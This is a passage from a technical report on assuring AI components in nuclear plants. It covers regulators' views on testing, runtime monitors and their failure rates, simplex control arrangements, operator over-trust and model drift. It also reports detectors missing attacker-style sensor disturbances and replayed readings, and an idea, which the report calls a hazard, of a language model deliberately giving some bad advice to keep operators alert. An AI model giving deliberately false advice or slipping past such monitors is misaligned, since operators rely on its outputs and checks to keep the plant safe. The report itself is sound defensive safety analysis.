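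Conventional rules limited the AI's outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions are met) stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control. The record therefore reflects the performance of the AI and these safeguards together. None of the accounts reports how often the limits restricted the AI's outputs. If this happened every week, the AI depended heavily on the limits, and if it never happened, the four years provide little evidence that the limits work.

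### Weld inspection and a sodium test loop

EPRI has tested AI as an aid to ultrasonic inspection, in which examiners use the echoes of sound waves to look for cracks. In *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, Czeszumska (2025) describes a model that flags suspicious regions and leaves the final decision to a qualified inspector. One example is the inspection of a reactor vessel head, the lid through which dozens of tubes pass at openings called penetrations. She compares 90 minutes of focused work with two minutes for each penetration, and gives a time of under three hours for analysing a full head.

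The team tested the model on more than five times as much data as traditional qualification of an inspection procedure requires. Czeszumska reported that the model accurately flagged flawed regions, including small and large cracks in several directions. She did not give the number of flaws, misses or false alarms, so the failure-free formula cannot be used to calculate a probability from this result. EPRI both developed and tested the tool, and its conclusion that an AI paired with a human analyst could qualify is a forecast.

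In the qualification she outlined, the developers freeze the model and run it on recorded data. It fails if it leaves any flawed region unflagged. Otherwise a candidate examines the flagged areas and has to meet the usual criteria for detections and false calls. The strict first step is necessary because an inspector who looks only at flagged areas cannot correct a miss. If the AI flags 95 per cent of flaws and the inspector recognises 95 per cent of those, together they find

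0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 per cent

which is less than either achieves alone. If the inspector examined everything and the AI checked independently, they would miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or one flaw in 400. The first arrangement saves the time and the second provides the extra protection, so a plant should not claim both benefits from the same arrangement.

ONR describes a related use case from Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station. One AI component would look for defects in radiographs of welds, and another would classify them as actionable or acceptable. The target is a 90 per cent probability of detecting actionable defects at 95 per cent confidence, which ONR calls the current industry standard. This is the first row of the table of failure-free tests, so 29 detections out of 29 would meet it, as would 45 out of 46. The developers trained and tested the models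 only on images that contained defects, so the tests can measure misses but not how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

A radiographer would examine every film on which the AI reported an actionable defect, but only a sample of those it had cleared. The sample has to be large to be informative. If one weld in a hundred has an actionable defect and the AI misses a tenth of them (invented figures), about one cleared film in a thousand shows a defect that the AI missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than this, the radiographer would have to examine nearly 3,000 cleared films and find no actionable defects.

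The sodium loop test of Argonne's diagnosis program, PRO-AID, provides fewer figures. According to Argonne National Laboratory (2026), the program finds faults such as sensor bias and cooling failures by comparing the plant with a virtual copy based on physical principles. In its announcement, the laboratory calls the test successful but does not give its length, the number of faults, or how many the program missed. A loop is a good place to obtain those numbers because engineers could create 29 real faults there in weeks. Argonne is also putting an AI system at an experimental facility through a full regulatory review with the NRC, which may produce more evidence that an outside assessor can check.

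### How much weight regulators give to testing

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider it impossible to gain significant assurance of safety from testing alone for most AI systems. They argue that a system's internal states multiply as it grows more complex, until adequate testing becomes infeasible. They also state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

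Adelard gives a more detailed version of the argument. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundaries, such as readings just above and below a trip limit, and infer that the program behaves predictably in between. A neural network may fail far from any boundary its testers can identify, so two correct answers reveal little about the inputs between them. In most applications a person also has to judge each answer, which limits the number of tests. This limit is serious for a language model that writes advice, but much less so for the feedwater detector, because engineers who inject a fault already know the right answer.

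Both arguments are convincing against trying to test every possible input, but they are weaker against statistical testing, which does not try to do so. If engineers draw 29 independent demands from the true operational profile and the component handles them all, the one-in-ten claim is valid however many internal states the component has. Adelard itself finds it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, since nobody can work out which inputs cause them. The regulators' statement that no method exists therefore seems too strong for a fixed model with a modest target and a known profile.

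In practice, though, those conditions exclude many of the uses that regulators worry about. Nobody knows the operational profile of accidents that have never happened, and even a target of one in a thousand is out of reach with the plant's own faults. The regulators add that earlier test results can quickly become obsolete if the model keeps learning. Their conclusion holds for a safety function, even though the argument from internal states does not establish it.

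#### Assuming that the AI fails

UK nuclear regulators and operators worked through two uses of AI in a pilot project in 2023, and Operations Engineer published an edited version of the report. The report advises users to assume that an AI component has failed or behaved in an unintended way wherever that could have significant consequences. They would set its failure probability to 1 until somebody develops methods to assess the uncertainty of AI.

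In the accident formula, *F* = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃, this means setting the AI layer's probability of failure to 1. With one initiating event a year and two other independent layers that each fail once in 100 occasions, the calculated accident frequency is one in 10,000 years, however well or badly the AI performs. If that frequency is acceptable, the operator does not need to prove the AI's reliability. The feedwater detector would pass easily, because the other layers and the regular calibrations protect the plant without it.

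One objection is that the rule ignores real improvements. A detector that catches nine drifts in ten makes the plant safer than one that catches none, but both count the same in the calculation, so an operator has less reason to pay for the better one. The rule is also no help where an AI offers a large benefit and no conventional layer can do the same job. The three regulators' glove box example, in which AI handles hazardous material to spare workers a radiation dose, suggests a more flexible approach that compares the harm from failure with the harm the AI prevents.

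A more technical difficulty is that a failure probability of 1 does not specify what the failed component does. For a detector, analysts can simply assume that it stays silent. A controller can also act wrongly, for example by closing a valve at the worst moment. This could start an accident as well as fail to stop one, so it raises *f* as well as *p*. The pilot's advice covers this by including unintended consequences, but analysts still have to identify them. They can do so if conventional limits restrict the controller to a few safe settings, but probably not if it can plan long sequences of actions across several systems.

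#### Relying on the rest of the system

According to ONR's 2026 report, the research it commissioned has so far found no suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. The research also found that AI combined with other technology could succeed in a wide range of nuclear uses. ONR now sees indications that a suitable architecture, meaning the arrangement of the AI and the systems around it, may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. This view is compatible with the first finding because it concerns confidence in the whole system rather than in the AI itself.

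Multiplication explains the appeal of architecture. Suppose that 29 tests show that an AI component fails less than once in ten demands, and 2,995 tests show that a separate conventional trip fails less than once in a thousand. If they fail independently, both fail together less than once in ten thousand demands. Testing the pair directly would have taken 29,956 demands. (Each of the two claims has its own 5 per cent allowance for error, so confidence in the combined claim is at least 90 per cent, not 95.)

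The whole saving depends on the assumption of independence, which is the weakness that Butler and Finelli identified in 1993. A common-cause failure, such as the loss of a sensor that the AI and the trip share, would cancel the saving, and thousands of separate tests with a working sensor would not reveal it. Engineers have to establish independence from the design by tracing which sensors, power supplies, software and people the layers share. Independence is easier to establish for a neural network and a mechanical relief valve than for two neural networks trained on the same records.

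The second layer also has to catch the right kind of error. In another of ONR's use cases, an AI component would pick out particular items of nuclear waste that operators now identify by eye. The manual process combines inspection with gamma-radiation checks and sends no waste to the wrong place, while the AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items. A separate gamma detector would check the radioactivity of the items the AI picks out. This would expose items picked out wrongly, but not items the AI had missed, because those would never reach the detector. To catch them, the operators would also need to check the waste the AI leaves behind.

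## Checking inputs and outputs while the plant runs

Test results apply only to conditions that resemble the tests. A runtime monitor is a separate check, made at the moment of use, on whether an input or output of the AI component is reliable. If it is not, the plant rejects the output and uses a fallback, such as a conventional controller or a technician's calibration.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

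*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine into operational design domain, out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitors. The table lists these types in the same order under plainer names.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example for the feedwater detector | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
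| Envelope monitor | Whether the plant is inside the operating envelope | Power is between 30 and 100 per cent, and at least 190 sensors are sending fresh data | Permitted conditions that the training data hardly cover |
| Familiarity monitor | Whether the input resembles the training data | The 200 readings fit together as they did in training | Familiar-looking inputs on which the model is wrong |
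| Behaviour monitor | Whether the model's internal values and outputs look as they do when it is right | The sensor scores do not jump about from minute to minute | Errors that the model makes in its usual manner |

A plant needs more than one kind of monitor because the training data never fill the whole envelope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adds that there are pockets inside the well-covered region where a model errs because of its structure or training. An envelope monitor detects neither problem, and a familiarity monitor detects only the gaps in the data.

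A faulty sensor makes the feedwater detector's input unfamiliar, so a familiarity monitor that rejected every unusual set of readings would block the detector's output whenever there was a fault to report. The monitor could instead accept inputs with one or two odd readings, which the detector is designed to find, and withhold the detector's result only when many sensors depart from the training data together. The screen should then show that the readings are unfamiliar, which may be the first sign of trouble in the plant.

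### What the monitors achieved in a runway test

Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in an image taken from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, within a defined range of approach positions and angles, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The envelope monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the range used in training. The familiarity monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness, and rejected values that were extreme for the training data. The behaviour monitor rejected outputs when the network's internal values fell outside the ranges seen in its correct answers during training.

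| Monitors in use | Errors accepted (% of all images) | Correct answers rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejected images that were errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Envelope | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Familiarity | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Behaviour | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected correct answers on 31 per cent of the images. The researchers conclude that systems monitored this way are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

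The last column, calculated from their figures, is more discouraging. The network would make errors on about 20 per cent of randomly chosen images, so the envelope and familiarity monitors were hardly better than chance at picking out errors. Together, the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images and left errors on 10.5 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors on 12 per cent. The envelope monitor is still worth having, because nobody has evidence that the network works outside the envelope.

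The familiarity monitor did much better when the researchers corrupted the images. With the strongest random noise, the network failed on 81.6 per cent of images and the monitor rejected all of them. But it also rejected nearly every image with the weakest noise, although the network was right on 68 per cent of those. One kind of blur at medium strength caused errors on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of them, probably because the blur barely changed the four properties it measured.

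The monitors can divide the work in the same way in a plant, but the numbers don't carry over. A plant already measures power, pump status and most other quantities that define its envelope, so an envelope monitor is easier to build there than for images. The consequences of a wrong rejection also depend on what the AI does. If the feedwater detector withholds a verdict, technicians rely on the calibrations they already do, but if an AI controller loses permission to act, something else may have to take over within seconds.

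### How the main checks work and how they fail

#### Range and physics checks

The simplest checks use limits that an engineer can write down. A reading *x* must stay between a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*, and must not change by more than *R* from one minute to the next:

*L* ≤ *x*(*t*) ≤ *U* and |*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)| ≤ *R*

A physics check measures how far several readings are from obeying a physical law. In the earlier water balance on a steam generator, the flows in and out disagreed by 15 kilograms a second. To decide whether that is too much, engineers compare it with normal instrument error. Suppose the typical errors are 2.5 kilograms a second for the feedwater meter, 5 for the steam meter and 0.5 for the drain. If they are independent, they combine to

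√(2.5² + 5² + 0.5²) ≈ 5.6

A limit of three times this is about 17, so the check would not raise an alarm for the meter that reads 15 too low. Averaging over an hour reduces random noise and allows a tighter limit, but it does not remove a steady bias in the steam meter. These checks are easy to verify, but they cover only the laws and limits someone has written down.

#### Mahalanobis distance

Two readings can each be normal and still not belong together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings **x** is from the average of the training data, taking into account how the readings usually vary together:

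*D* = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)]

Here **μ** contains each sensor's average reading, and the covariance matrix **Σ** describes how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair moves together. Suppose two neighbouring flow meters have a correlation of 0.95. If both read two standard deviations above average, *D* is only 2.0, because they usually rise together. If one reads one standard deviation above average and the other reads one below, *D* is 6.3, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

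The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Data from 40 and 100 per cent power form two clouds, and the average lies between them, where the plant may never have operated. A completely new state near that average would still have a small distance from it. The covariance matrix for 200 sensors also has 20,100 different entries to estimate. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar cases best of the methods compared, but it tended to fit the calibration data too closely.

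Even a well-estimated distance measures unfamiliarity, not error. The reactor-accident surrogate in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* uses the distance to send unfamiliar scenarios to the full physics code. If one takes a very bad prediction and a better one at random, the bad one has the larger distance about 90 per cent of the time. (A prediction counted as very bad if simply using each quantity's average would have been more accurate.)

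With the limit set to accept about 40 per cent of predictions, none of the accepted ones was that bad. But on average 8.8 per cent of them still broke an engineering tolerance, for example by getting the peak temperature at the core exit wrong by more than 100°C. The researchers chose the 40 per cent level using the same scenarios, so results might be worse on new ones.

#### Autoencoder reconstruction error

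An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on healthy data, it should rebuild healthy readings well and strange ones badly. For 200 sensors, the reconstruction error is

*E* = (1/200) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

where *x̂*ᵢ is the rebuilt value of reading *x*ᵢ. Engineers usually set the alarm threshold from the spread of *E* on normal data, as *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) does for signals from a nuclear reactor.

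Averaging can hide a fault in one sensor. Suppose engineers measure readings in standard deviations and each squared error is normally about 0.01. If one sensor is wrong by one standard deviation and the network rebuilds its true value, *E* rises only from 0.010 to 0.015. The plant should therefore also check each sensor's error separately.

A more basic problem is that an autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar inputs too well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing such detectors, lists this as the method's main limitation. Reconstruction error was among the worst methods in the inspection study, where the underlying video model rebuilt images so well that even a video of a failure produced little error.

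#### Ensemble disagreement

Engineers can train several models for the same task, each from a different random start or on a different part of the data, and measure how much their answers differ. For *M* models with predictions *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*ₘ and average *ȳ*, the spread is

*s* = √[Σ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *ȳ*)² ÷ (*M* − 1)]

Suppose that five models predict a flow of 512, 513, 514, 515 and 516 kilograms a second. Their average is 514 and their spread (standard deviation) is 1.6. In an unfamiliar condition they might predict 480, 494, 505, 530 and 551. The average only falls to 512, but the spread rises to 28, so the plant should not rely on that average. The method takes five times as much computing as a single model, and it fails when all five models have learned the same mistake.

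#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a limit with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Engineers set aside *n* healthy examples that the model did not see in training, and calculate a score for each, for instance the difference between the predicted and actual flow. They arrange the scores from smallest to largest and choose as the limit *q* the one in position

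⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *α* is the permitted false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and a rate of 1 per cent, the limit is the 990th score. If that score is 6 kilograms a second and the model predicts 515, any reading from 509 to 521 passes.

The guarantee holds because the score of a new healthy example from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only ten of those places are above the limit. Engineers do not need to know the shape of the error distribution or how the model works, but the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this condition as a statistical way of saying that a process is stable and under control.

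In a plant that condition often fails, for example during an accident or when equipment slowly ages. Two further limits apply even when it holds:

- **The rate is an average.** If power changes during 2 per cent of the time, a detector could raise false alarms in half of those minutes and none at any other time, and still meet a limit of 1 per cent.
- **The guarantee does not cover misses.** A model with large errors gets a wide interval, which keeps false alarms down but lets more faults pass.

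Nuclear engineers took up conformal prediction only recently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) reported no known application in the field, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026) used it to put limits on predictions of how much reactor materials swell. Outside the nuclear industry, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) used a conformal limit to determine when a backup controller takes over from a robot that is likely to spill a bottle.

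#### Confident errors on familiar-looking inputs

All four statistical methods can miss an error that was already present in their training data. Suppose that deposits made a flow meter read 2 per cent too high throughout the years when those data were collected. If the meter still has this error, its readings have a small Mahalanobis distance, and the autoencoder reconstructs them accurately. The models in the ensemble give similar predictions, and the readings fall within the conformal limit because the calibration data contain the same bias. Adding more statistical monitors based on the same records would not help. A water balance or a calibration against a separate instrument could reveal the error, since neither relies on those records.

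### Working out the alarm budget

The plant allows the feedwater detector one false alarm a month. Thirty days contain 30 × 1,440 = 43,200 minutes, so if all 200 sensors together count as one judgement a minute, the permitted rate is about 1 in 43,200. (The earlier figure of one in nine million counted each sensor separately.)

At that rate there are about 12.2 false alarms a year. With four real faults a year and 90 per cent of them caught, there are 3.6 real alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

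3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 12.2) ≈ 23 per cent

The earlier estimate of one in four assumed that the detector caught every fault. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise no more than one false alarm in about 100 days.

If each of three runtime monitors also wrongly rejects the detector's output once a month, staff get about 36 more interruptions a year. The plant should therefore set one limit on false alarms for the detector and monitors together, and give each a share of it.

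#### Why successive minutes are not separate evidence

False alarms tend to persist from one minute to the next, so the plant counts an unbroken run on one sensor as a single alarm. If these runs average 20 minutes, a detector that meets its budget is in false alarm for 20 minutes out of 43,200, or one in 2,160, and would fail a test that counted each minute as a separate alarm.

Dependence can also make weak evidence look strong. A month of healthy data has enough minutes for a conformal limit of 1 in 43,200, but it may contain only a few dozen separate situations. Calibrating on longer periods is better. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which concerns robots, limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run instead of at each step.

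The feedwater detector could use days in the same way. Engineers take the highest score from each of 365 healthy days and permit a false alarm on one healthy day in 30. The conformal formula gives position ⌈366 × 29/30⌉ = 354, so the threshold is the twelfth-highest daily maximum. Days are not fully independent, since a hot week affects all seven, but they are much closer to independent than minutes are.

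A plant can also require the score to stay high for several minutes before raising an alarm. This removes brief false alarms but delays real ones. The delay is acceptable for the feedwater detector, which has four hours to detect a fault, but a controller or a protection system usually can't wait several minutes.

### Eleven detectors at a fixed alarm budget

Many published comparisons average a detector's performance over thresholds that no control room would use. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, first fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent of healthy samples and then measured how much each detector caught. With one sample every 30 seconds, that rate means about three false alarms a day. He tested 11 detectors at Argonne National Laboratory on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and on a real test facility that circulates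 liquid sodium.

The tests altered recorded data to imitate an attacker who keeps each sensor's readings within their usual limits. The table gives the percentage of altered samples that the best detector of each type caught when the simulated attack was moderately severe. The four statistical detectors include one based on the Mahalanobis distance, and the two neural ones are an autoencoder and a forecasting network.

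| Disturbance | Statistical, simulator | Statistical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Loss of sensor precision, with noise | 100 | 100 | 79 | 0 |
| Related readings shifted together | 100 | 100 | 41 | 2 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100 | 100 | 1 | 12 |
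| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100 | 6 | 34 | 1 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plant that chose a neural detector for its perfect score on simulated drift would have caught only a tenth of the altered samples on the real loop. The statistical detectors kept their scores in most rows but did much worse on the flow oscillation. Each figure comes from the best detector for that disturbance, so a single detector may not have achieved all the scores in a column. The replayed readings also looked familiar because they were genuine healthy data from an earlier time, and no detector in the table flagged them. A data link that accidentally resent old readings might have the same effect.

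The detectors' ranking carried over from one process to the other better than their scores did, but not reliably. At the 0.1 per cent budget, about 22 per cent of detector pairs swapped order. At moderate severity, the rankings agreed so weakly that the agreement could be due to chance, and Blakely claims only a positive association.

Detectors of the same type also differed in which faults they caught. A detector that measures how fast readings change could not detect a constant shift, because such a shift leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged. It rated a sensor stuck at one value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because the stuck sensor's readings did not change. Detectors that compare the level of the readings caught the stuck sensor easily. Conventional limit alarms raised no false alarms, but they missed all of the moderate disturbances. A plant should therefore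 combine checks that measure different things, even if one of them has the best average score.

The study does not prove that neural detectors are worse in general. Almost 97 per cent of the labelled segments of the real record were steady operation, and Blakely expects that learned models might do better in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or changes product. The two processes also differ in ways other than one being simulated. Blakely tested the detectors on the same period they were trained on, so the results do not show how well they would work the following year.

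The main obstacle to using these figures for the feedwater detector is the plant's limit of one false alarm a month. A rate of 0.1 per cent of minutes would allow 43 false minutes a month, or 43 false alarms if each came separately. The engineers would have to use their own data to find out how many faults the detector still catches at the stricter threshold.

### What happens when the plant rejects an output

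#### Limits on the output

Some protection works without anyone judging whether the AI is right. Conventional equipment can restrict what an AI controller is able to do. If the AI asks for a valve position *u*, the equipment applies

*u*(applied) = min(max(*u*, *u*ₘᵢₙ), *u*ₘₐₓ)

so with limits of 35 and 65 per cent open, a request for 90 becomes 65. A second limit can restrict how fast the valve moves. The limits should be in a separate device, so that a fault in the AI's software cannot change them. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, calls this confinement and argues that engineers can test a controller with few inputs and outputs for its intended use, while backup safety systems deal with the consequences if it fails.

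The result can be bad even when every output is within the limits. A valve setting of 65 per cent may be safe for five minutes but overfill a vessel if held for an hour. Fixed limits therefore work best for processes where no permitted setting becomes dangerous when held for a long time.

#### The simplex arrangement

The simplex arrangement checks the state of the plant as well as the AI's latest command. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, credits the idea to Lui Sha in 2001. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The arrangement does not verify the learned controller but lets it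 act only while the conditions for safety still hold, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

The monitor has to switch while the simpler controller can still recover. Suppose that an AI controls the water level in a steam generator, normally at 50 per cent of the measured range, and that the reactor trips at 20 per cent. In the worst case, the level falls another 8 points after the conventional controller takes over. Sensor error may account for 2 points and switching delay for 1, so the monitor has to switch at

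20 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 31 per cent

If the conventional controller were slower and needed 15 points to recover, the switch would have to happen at 38 per cent, and the AI would have 12 points of room below the normal level instead of 19. A plant that wants to give its AI more freedom may therefore have to improve the conventional controller first. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* by choosing between several verified controllers according to the situation. They report that their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

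If the monitor returns control to the AI as soon as the level passes 31 per cent, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. The plant can prevent this by requiring the level to stay near normal for, say, half an hour before the AI resumes.

One attraction of the arrangement is that the safety case covers the monitor and the simple controller, so in principle the plant could replace the AI without redoing the safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying such arrangements does not allow this. A plant should at least check whether its tests of the monitor relied on how the old AI behaved, because a new one may bring the plant into states where the monitor's measurements are less accurate.

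#### The independent safety loop

If the only level sensor reads too high, the AI, the monitor and the simple controller can all make the same mistake. The protection system helps because it reads separate sensors and acts at fixed limits, whichever controller is in charge. Bye calls this the safety loop and does not consider it ready for AI. He suggests that an AI outside the loop can be acceptable if the safety claim rests on traditional systems.

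More copies of the same software would add little protection, because they would all share the same faults. *GURU* cites operating experience in which these shared faults are the main common-cause concern in digital control equipment. The established defence is diversity, which means building each layer differently.

### People as monitors and as the fallback

Plants often name a person as the final check on an AI. Experiments suggest that people are less dependable in this role than their skill at the task itself would indicate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of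 mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

The study tested radiologists rather than plant operators, and its simulated AI was wrong unusually often. But the participants were experts doing a familiar task, so inexperience cannot explain the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. It also reports that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems that an automated system did not flag. The equivalent for the feedwater detector would be a technician ignoring an odd reading because no alarm has appeared.

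*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found such over-trust and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. Dratsch and colleagues' result is an exception, so a plant should not assume that its experts are immune.

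Staff can also trust an AI too little. If three out of four alarms are false, an engineer may start to ignore the real ones too. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. The bad advice would be a new hazard in a real control room, but instructors could try this method in a training simulator. At the plant, engineers could add artificial sensor faults to a copy of the data and record whether staff investigate them, as long as nobody acts on the false readings.

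#### How much time people need

Before a person can take over, they have to notice the problem, understand it, choose an action and carry it out. The handover works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

Operators can take a very long time to understand a fault. At Three Mile Island, they took 138 minutes. Many nuclear designs therefore avoid relying on operators for the first 30 minutes or so after a fault. If an AI controller wrongly closes a feedwater valve and the reactor will trip within two minutes, a conventional controller should take over first and the operator later.

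AI may lengthen these times by leaving operators with less to do. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after long periods of monitoring only, and whether their skills will decline, but he gives no measurements. A plant can measure response times in a full-scope simulator, where instructors let a crew supervise the AI for several uneventful hours, make the AI fail without an alarm, and time the response. By the failure-free formula, 29 successes out of 29 would support a claim that crews respond in time at least nine times in ten. But few plants have 29 crews, and a crew that has done the exercise once will expect the failure next time.

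### When the monitor is itself a learned component

Autoencoders and most behaviour monitors are learned, so they can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, just like the AI system they check. Envelope monitors, range checks and the water balance can avoid this problem because engineers can write them as rules and verify them like other plant software.

A learned monitor can still help if it fails on different occasions from the component it checks. Suppose the AI gets one output in 100 wrong and the monitor catches four in five of these errors. One output in 500 is then an undetected error. If both were trained on the same incomplete records and the monitor catches only one error in five, one output in 125 is an undetected error, which is hardly better than the one in 100 with no monitor.

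*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such shared faults as common in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The runway test shows why. The behaviour monitor used the network's own internal values and caught only about 6 per cent of the errors at the strongest noise level, while the separate familiarity monitor caught them all. Hodge and colleagues similarly distinguish detectors built into a model, which are efficient but closely tied to it, from detectors wrapped around it, which are more independent.

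The plant should test the monitor separately, against a requirement that engineers can measure. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, not just asking for a "robust" detector. For the feedwater detector, the monitor might have to reject at least nine in ten of the detector's wrong verdicts and no more than one correct verdict a month. To support the nine-in-ten rate with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor would have to reject all of 29 wrong verdicts that engineers had not used to adjust it. Collecting these takes longer with a better detector, because it produces fewer wrong verdicts.

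The last layer of protection must be something people can verify without a learned model, such as a relief valve or a trip with its own sensors. If it keeps the plant safe when both the AI and its monitor are wrong, an imperfect monitor can still be worth having.

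## Detecting drift and managing changes to the model

Runtime monitors check one input or output at a time, so they can miss a decline in an AI component that is visible only over weeks or months. This decline happens because the plant changes while the model stays as it was when training ended.

Data drift is a change in how often different inputs occur, so that the plant's data stop resembling the training data. Model drift, which researchers usually call concept drift, is a change in the right answer for a given input, so that the relationships the model learned no longer hold. Suppose the feedwater detector learned that a certain pump speed delivers 500 kilograms of water a second. A very hot summer that brings temperatures absent from the training data causes data drift, but the pump still delivers 500 at that speed. A new pump that delivers 510 at the same speed causes model drift,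 and the detector is then wrong even if every reading stays within its usual range.

| Change at the plant | Effect | Type of drift |
|---|---|---|
| A new season | Cooling water is warmer than in the training data | Mostly data drift |
| A technician recalibrates a flow meter | Its readings jump by 1 per cent, and the detector may report the corrected meter as faulty | Both, and sudden |
| Fuel reload | The same control rod movement changes the power by a different amount | Model drift, mainly for an AI controller |
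| Fouling of a feedwater heater | The same flows transfer less heat each month | Model drift, gradual |
| A replaced pump | More water flows at the same pump speed | Model drift, sudden |

Fouling of a heater is a real change in the plant that the model ought to learn, but fouling can also affect a flow meter, where it is a sensor fault that the detector ought to report. In both cases, the readings and the model slowly diverge. If engineers retrain the model without finding out which has fouled, they may train it to treat a faulty meter's readings as normal.

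*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Seasonal changes recur, so a detector trained on data from January to June will appear to drift every autumn. Training it on a full year of data prevents this.

### Measured cases of drift

Most evidence of drift comes from outside nuclear plants. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested an anomaly detector on an industrial testbed, using a model trained on data from 2017. The detector failed on data from July and December 2019, when small shifts in a few sensors were enough to set off repeated alarms. Recalibration reduced false alarms to a manageable level, but the detector still could not detect anomalies properly. The researchers concluded that the relationships in the testbed had changed and that retraining was the most reliable remedy.

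A plant that tracked only false alarms would have considered the recalibrated model fixed. The model could have failed at any time in the two years between the data sets, so that interval does not show how long it lasted.

*BALLAST* (2026), a study of defences against cyberattacks on industrial control systems, examined equipment wear in simulation. The researchers changed the equipment settings in a digital twin (a software copy of the plant) while keeping the simulated plant the same. The twin needed retraining once the mismatch passed about 15 per cent. The researchers estimate that retraining would take two to four days using recent logs, but they have not measured this. A separate check in the same system compares sensor readings with the equipment's nominal behaviour. It does not use the twin, so it could not have revealed that the twin was out of date.

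These results do not show how long drift goes unnoticed at a large plant. A report by NIST, the US standards institute, lists the difficulty of detecting a decline in performance among the main problems of monitoring deployed AI, according to Executive Gov. A plant can collect its own evidence by recording the dates when the plant changed, when the statistics first moved, and when somebody noticed the drift in each episode.

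### What to track when the right answer comes late

The best measure of drift is the error rate, but calculating it requires knowing the right answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that these are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers measure drift in the data instead. For the feedwater detector, the right answer may arrive only when a technician next calibrates the sensor, perhaps a year later. The plant therefore has to combine several indirect measures, each of which misses something.

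#### Input distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares recent readings from a sensor with its training data. For each value *x*, engineers calculate the share of readings at or below *x* in both sets. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

*D* = max |*F*(training)(*x*) − *F*(recent)(*x*)|

If 70 per cent of the cooling-water temperatures in the training data were at or below 18°C, but only 25 per cent of last month's were, *D* is at least 0.45.

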